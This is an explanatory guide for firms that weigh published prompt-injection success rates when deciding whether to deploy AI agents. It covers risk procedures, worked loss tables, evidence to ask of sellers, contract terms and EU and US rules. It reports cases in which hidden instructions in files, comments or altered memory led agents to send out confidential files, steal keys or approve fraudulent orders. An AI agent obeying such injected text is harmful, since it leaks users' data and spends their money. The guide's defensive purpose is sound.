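Insurance can still be worth buying before the evidence improves. The firm in the earlier example has an agent that saves it £150,000 a year but has a 1% yearly chance of causing a £9 million loss. If an insurer covered the whole loss for £130,000 a year, the firm would keep only £20,000 of the savings, but a breach would no longer wipe out most of its capital.

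That policy would help partners who need the firm to survive, but not those who need client files never to leave the firm. The insurer could pay for lawyers, investigators and compensation, but it couldn't make a client's merger plans secret again once a competitor had them. Even AIUC, which has a commercial interest in encouraging deployment, tells financial regulators that the institution using an agent must decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

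## How does a published rate become a deployment decision?

A buyer needs four numbers to estimate its absolute risk: the published rate, the number of outside documents the agent will read, the share of those documents that carry an attack, and the loss from each successful attack. The buyer can control the loss, and if it limits that first, the published rate will often no longer affect the decision.

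### The procedure

1. Name the unacceptable outcome. The risk owner writes down a particular loss, such as client files leaving the firm, and says whether it must be impossible or only very unlikely. "A successful injection" is usually too broad, because many injections don't cause that loss.
2. List what the agent can read and change. The list includes every source that an outsider can write to, every file the agent can open and every tool it can use.
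3. Remove the paths to the unacceptable outcome, by taking away a tool, a permission or a connection.
4. Estimate the absolute risk for whatever remains.
5. Stress the estimate. Repeat it with a success rate from adaptive tests and with more attacks than expected.
6. Decide. If the firm could live with the stressed estimate, it can deploy the agent. If not, it goes back to step 3 or leaves the work to people.
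7. Set triggers for review, so that a later change to the product or the threat reopens the decision.

Step 2 takes more care than it appears to. VentureBeat describes an attack that PromptArmor's researchers found in Claude Cowork in early 2026, using instructions hidden in a file in the user's own folder. Cowork ran in a closed environment that could contact only approved addresses, but one of those was Anthropic's service for running its models, and the hidden instructions got Cowork to send the user's confidential files out through it. A buyer who had listed only email and web browsing as ways for data to leave would have missed this route.

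### A worked example

The firm in this example is invented, and so are its figures. Its agent reads 600,000 outside documents a year, and one in 10,000 carries an attack, so the agent meets 60 attacks a year. The expected number of breaches is

documents × share carrying an attack × success rate

The table uses three success rates. The lowest, 0.2%, is Anthropic's figure for one attempt against Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark. The middle rate assumes attackers who adapt a little, and the highest assumes a skilled attacker who targets this product, like Johann Rehberger, whose attack on auto mode worked in three of five runs.

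| Success rate per attack | Expected breaches a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 5% | 3 | 95% |
| 60% | 36 | over 99.9% |

A breach here means only that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose a firm is considering three agents that would read the same documents. A summariser condenses them for staff and cannot send data out. A support agent can refund a customer up to $200, and a treasury agent can send up to $5 million. The three agents' expected yearly losses are very different.

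| Agent | At 0.2% | At 5% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | no data leaves | no data leaves | no data leaves |
| Support agent | $24 | $600 | $7,200 |
| Treasury agent | $600,000 | $15 million | $180 million |

The firm cannot accept a leak of confidential files through the summariser. The software displays each summary as plain text, without links or images that could carry data to an outside address. An attacker who hijacks the summariser 36 times a year therefore gets no data out, although 36 of the 600,000 summaries may be false. The firm adds a rule that nobody may pay, sign or delete anything based on a summary alone. It also forbids other agents from acting on the summaries, since an agent with an email tool could send confidential data out. The firm can then deploy the summariser without knowing the attack success rate.

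The support agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote in, and the payment system allows one refund per request. If all 60 attacks succeeded, the firm would lose $12,000 a year. The agent saves $80,000 a year in staff time, so it is worth having even if the model resists no attacks. It would take 400 successful attacks a year to cancel the savings. The weak point in this argument is the number 60, which may rise if word gets around that the agent gives away money. The firm therefore limits total refunds to $3,000 a day and checks them every week, so at most $21,000, including genuine refunds, can go out between checks.

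These limits work only if the payment system enforces them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* mentions a purchasing agent with a $10,000 approval limit. Attackers altered its memory so that it acted as if the limit were $500,000, and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed.

The treasury agent saves the firm $300,000 a year. Even at a 0.2% attack success rate, its expected annual loss is twice that. The risk owner also accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $5 million through the agent. With 60 attacks a year, each attack could have at most about a 1 in 60,000 chance of success, or 0.0017%. The published rate is 120 times that limit. If a product were ten times as robust as Opus 5, its rate would still be 12 times the limit.

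More testing wouldn't settle the matter either. The 0.2% rate is based on about two successful attacks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.56% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 0.0017%, testers would need about 180,000 independent trials without a successful attack.

So the firm returns to step 3. It could let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them. Or the bank could pay only accounts on a list that staff have confirmed by telephone and the agent can't edit. With the list in place, a hijacked agent could still pay a real supplier too much or too early, but the firm can usually get that money back. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) associates agents with repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Preparing payments fits that description reasonably well, but sending $5 million based on an outsider's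 invoice does not.

### Which input matters most

The expected loss is the product of the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss. The firm knows more about some inputs than others. The next table starts from the treasury agent's middle case, an expected loss of $15 million, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents a year | 500,000 to 700,000 | $12.5 million to $17.5 million |
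| Share carrying an attack | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million to $150 million |
| Success rate | 0.2% to 60% | $600,000 to $180 million |
| Loss per success | $200 to $5 million | $600 to $15 million |

The firm can read the number of documents from its mail logs, so that input adds little uncertainty. The success rate is the most uncertain input, with a 300-fold range, followed by the share of documents carrying an attack. The loss per success has the widest range, 25,000-fold, but it isn't uncertain because the firm chooses it by setting the agent's payment limit. An hour spent on that limit will usually improve the decision more than a week spent comparing system cards.

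The share of documents that carry an attack is hard to estimate, even from the firm's own records. If staff searched 30,000 past documents and found no attacks, the true share could still be 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which is the figure in the example. Staff might also miss attacks that look like ordinary text, and a low share last year is weak evidence of what attackers will do after the firm gives an agent access to money.

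The firm should also test the assumption that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all 60 are copies of one hidden text that either works or doesn't, a 5% success rate means a 5% chance of at least one success in the year, compared with 95% if the attacks are independent. But in a year when the text works, all 60 attacks could succeed, and the treasury agent could lose $300 million if nobody stopped it. The expected loss is $15 million either way.

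For some agents between the support agent and the treasury agent, the decision does depend on the success rate. Suppose the same firm considers a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to $20,000 and saves $100,000 a year. At the three success rates, the firm would lose $2,400, $60,000 or $720,000 a year. It would break even at a rate of about 8%. If it could absorb several bad orders, it would want to know whether the product's rate is above or below 8%.

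### Evidence to demand from the seller

A buyer in that position should ask for five things:

- the attack success rate on the surface the agent will use, with the unit counted and the number of attempts;
- the result of an adaptive test, with a description of the attacker and how many tries it had;
- results with the same safeguards that the buyer will receive;
- who wrote and held the attacks, and whether the seller saw them or trained on them before the test;
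- the exact model version and settings tested, and the date.

Buyers can easily misjudge whether a published rate includes safeguards they will have. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat warns that the 0.5% came from Anthropic's own products, and that companies connecting their own software directly to the model don't get those safeguards. At 60 attacks a year, those rates mean about 19 breaches without the safeguards and 0.3 with them. The buyer should have the seller confirm in writing which figure applies.

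VentureBeat also recommends that buyers put two clauses in the request for proposals, the document that invites sellers to bid. One requires the seller to have tested the model with an attacker that rewrites its attacks against it, and the other requires someone outside the company to have tried to break the model. Government research supports the first clause. After experiments on hijacked agents, NIST concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, even for systems that already resist known attacks.

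Outsiders can test a model through a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find flaws. Anthropic ran one for a week on Opus 4.8. It published the Opus 5 system card before that model's bounty was ready and promised to add the results later. A buyer should ask for them, since bounty participants attack the latest model directly.

Another useful question for the seller is what would change its mind. In a separate report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, Anthropic listed conditions under which its safety conclusions would no longer hold, such as a model scoring above 60% on a test of evading monitors. VentureBeat suggests asking every seller of agents for an equivalent list. For prompt injection, one condition could be a published attack that succeeds in more than a stated share of the seller's test scenarios.

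If a seller has no answer to some of these requests, the buyer should treat the surface as untested and use the pessimistic row of the table. That row was good enough for the summariser and the support agent.

### What the buyer's own test can add

The seller's figures come from its own environment, but a buyer's agent has different instructions, permissions and data, which only a test of that agent can cover. Independent tests can also measure things a seller leaves out. VentureBeat cites an evaluation of GPT-5.2 by the testing company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could spread the attack over several conversation turns. OpenAI's card for that model had no comparable figure.

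A test of realistic size could settle the question for the purchasing agent. By the rule of three, about 36 independent scenarios with no successful attack would support a rate below 8%. The testers should attack adaptively and count a scenario as broken if any of their tries works. If they break ten of the 36, the firm knows it needs a lower order limit. The firm could also skip the test and set the limit at $1,500. Even if all 60 attacks succeeded, they would then cost at most $90,000, which is less than the agent saves. Whether the firm can do this depends on how many of its orders exceed $1,500.

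No buyer can test the treasury agent well enough. Running 300 scenarios would be a large project for most firms, and even if none led to a breach, the agent could still average 0.6 breaches a year.

The buyer can learn more, for less money, by testing the limits around the model. An engineer replaces the model with a short script that requests whatever an attacker would want, such as a refund of $201, a second refund on the same request, or an upload to an unknown address. The payment system and the firewall should refuse every request. They apply fixed rules the same way each time, so one refusal is much stronger evidence than one failed injection against the model. The engineer still has to think of the right requests, which is another reason to write a complete list in step 2.

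The firm can also test its staff by putting harmless injections in the agent's real mail and recording how long employees take to notice that the agent followed one. If the weekly refund check turns out to happen once a month, the most the agent can refund between checks rises from $21,000 to more than $90,000.

VentureBeat advises setting a pass threshold before any agent goes live. The risk owner should choose it before seeing the results, because a team that has spent three months building an agent will find reasons to excuse a narrow failure.

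### What should reopen the decision

The triggers for reviewing a deployment decision should follow from the reason for it. The firm approved the summariser because no data could leave, so it should review that decision if the summariser gets a new tool or connection, or if the software changes how it displays summaries. For the support agent, the trigger is a higher refund limit or a run of unexplained refunds. A new model version doesn't matter much to either decision, as long as the limits stay in place.

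The firm's decision about the purchasing agent depended on the attack success rate, which can rise with a new model version. OpenAI's robustness score for attacks through connectors, the tools that link a model to other services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI didn't describe this as a regression. If those rates applied to the purchasing agent's 60 attacks, the upgrade would raise the expected loss from $2,400 to about $44,000 a year.

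The firm should also watch the number of attacks. It expects 60 a year, or five a month. If attacks arrive independently, the chance of 12 or more in a given month is only about 1 in 180, so a month with 12 is a good reason to revise the estimate. A newly published technique that works on the same product is also a good reason, even if the firm hasn't seen it used.

### Contract terms

The firm will learn about some of these changes only if the seller tells it, so the most useful contract terms require the seller to disclose information. Terms that shift losses to the seller also help, but usually less than buyers hope.

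A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true. A seller can warrant facts within its control, such as that the published results came from the version and safeguards it is supplying, that it will keep those safeguards on, and that it didn't train the product on the attacks in the test. No sensible seller will warrant that injections never succeed. If a warranted fact is false, the buyer has a claim without proving that the product was generally insecure. Standard software terms often disclaim everything the contract doesn't expressly promise, so in a dispute the buyer may be unable to rely on a figure that appears only in a sales presentation.

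A liability cap limits what the seller pays if it breaks the contract. Sellers often set it at one year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost business. If each of the firm's agents costs $60,000 a year, such a cap would cover 300 false refunds by the support agent but only 1.2% of a single $5 million payment by the treasury agent. The buyer can negotiate a higher cap for security failures, and should check whether the seller could pay it. To recover anything under the contract, the buyer must also show that the seller broke it. If an injection succeeds against a product that works as described, the seller may owe nothing, and the buyer has to bear the loss or claim on its own insurance.

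Whether vendors notify customers of security incidents deserves more attention than it usually gets. The researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub by putting instructions in titles and comments that the agents read, and stole access keys in each case. The Next Web reports that the companies paid for the findings, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, but published no security advisories. Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Customers on older versions might never have learned that they were exposed, and their scanning software had no database entry to look for.

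The contract should therefore require notice of any confirmed attack that works on the buyer's version, within a fixed period such as 72 hours, even if nobody has used it against a customer. The contract also needs its own definition of an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, including telling affected parties. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) But it covers "uninstructed" actions, and its definition excludes anything an adversary directed the agent to do. A seller could follow all ten practices and never report a prompt injection, so a buyer who copies that definition into a contract would lose the protection it wanted.

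The last term should require the seller to give notice before it replaces the model, rerun the agreed tests on the new version and let the buyer stay on the old one while checking the results. Thirty days would match the period VentureBeat suggests for checking a seller's claims against independent tests before expanding a deployment. Small customers may not get this term from a large AI company, but they can still choose a product that lets them stay on a fixed model version, or they can set limits that don't depend on the version.

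### Legal duties

The most specific law is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits many prompt injections. The article requires an "appropriate" level of protection but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring protection.

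These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting job applications and scoring credit. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date can stay there without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly. Sellers and regulators may well disagree about whether a new underlying model is a significant change.

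Many office agents will never come under Article 15. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, recruitment tools, credit decisions and safety components in transport. None of the agents in the worked example fits, although the summariser probably would if the firm used it to sort job applicants. A treasury agent that can lose $5 million isn't high-risk, because the categories cover risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's financial losses.

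The July 2026 changes to the EU AI Act help buyers who build a high-risk system from someone else's product. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that when a company modifies a system enough to become its legal provider, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by expressly ruling out high-risk uses, so a buyer should check the product's terms before starting work.

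The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for objective advertising claims before making them, and a company that says "tests show" something must have those tests. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said Workado had trained the detector to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general material. A seller that advertised a browser product using a success rate measured on a coding agent would be making a similar mistake.

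The FTC's rules give sellers a reason to keep their claims narrow and their test records in order. They help less once a buyer has suffered a loss, because only the government can enforce the FTC Act. The buyer's legal claim will usually depend on the contract, so the seller's figure belongs in the contract as a warranty.

### Government testing and outside audits

At the start of 2026, CAISI, the US government centre that tested DeepSeek's models for hijacking, looked like a promising source of neutral evidence. In January, it asked companies and researchers for case studies and best practices on securing agents. It wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that the answers might inform its evaluations and technical guidelines.

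The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan in October to move three of its senior officials. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its earlier findings are still useful, but a buyer deciding now can't count on it to publish results on current models.

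Private audits may fill part of the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

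The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A seller could therefore truthfully say it has an outside auditor before that auditor has examined anything. The published list also doesn't mention prompt injection. A buyer who hears about an audit should ask whether it covers injection on the surface and with the safeguards the buyer will use, when the auditor will report, and whether customers can read the result. Until there is a report, the audit shouldn't change the buyer's estimate.
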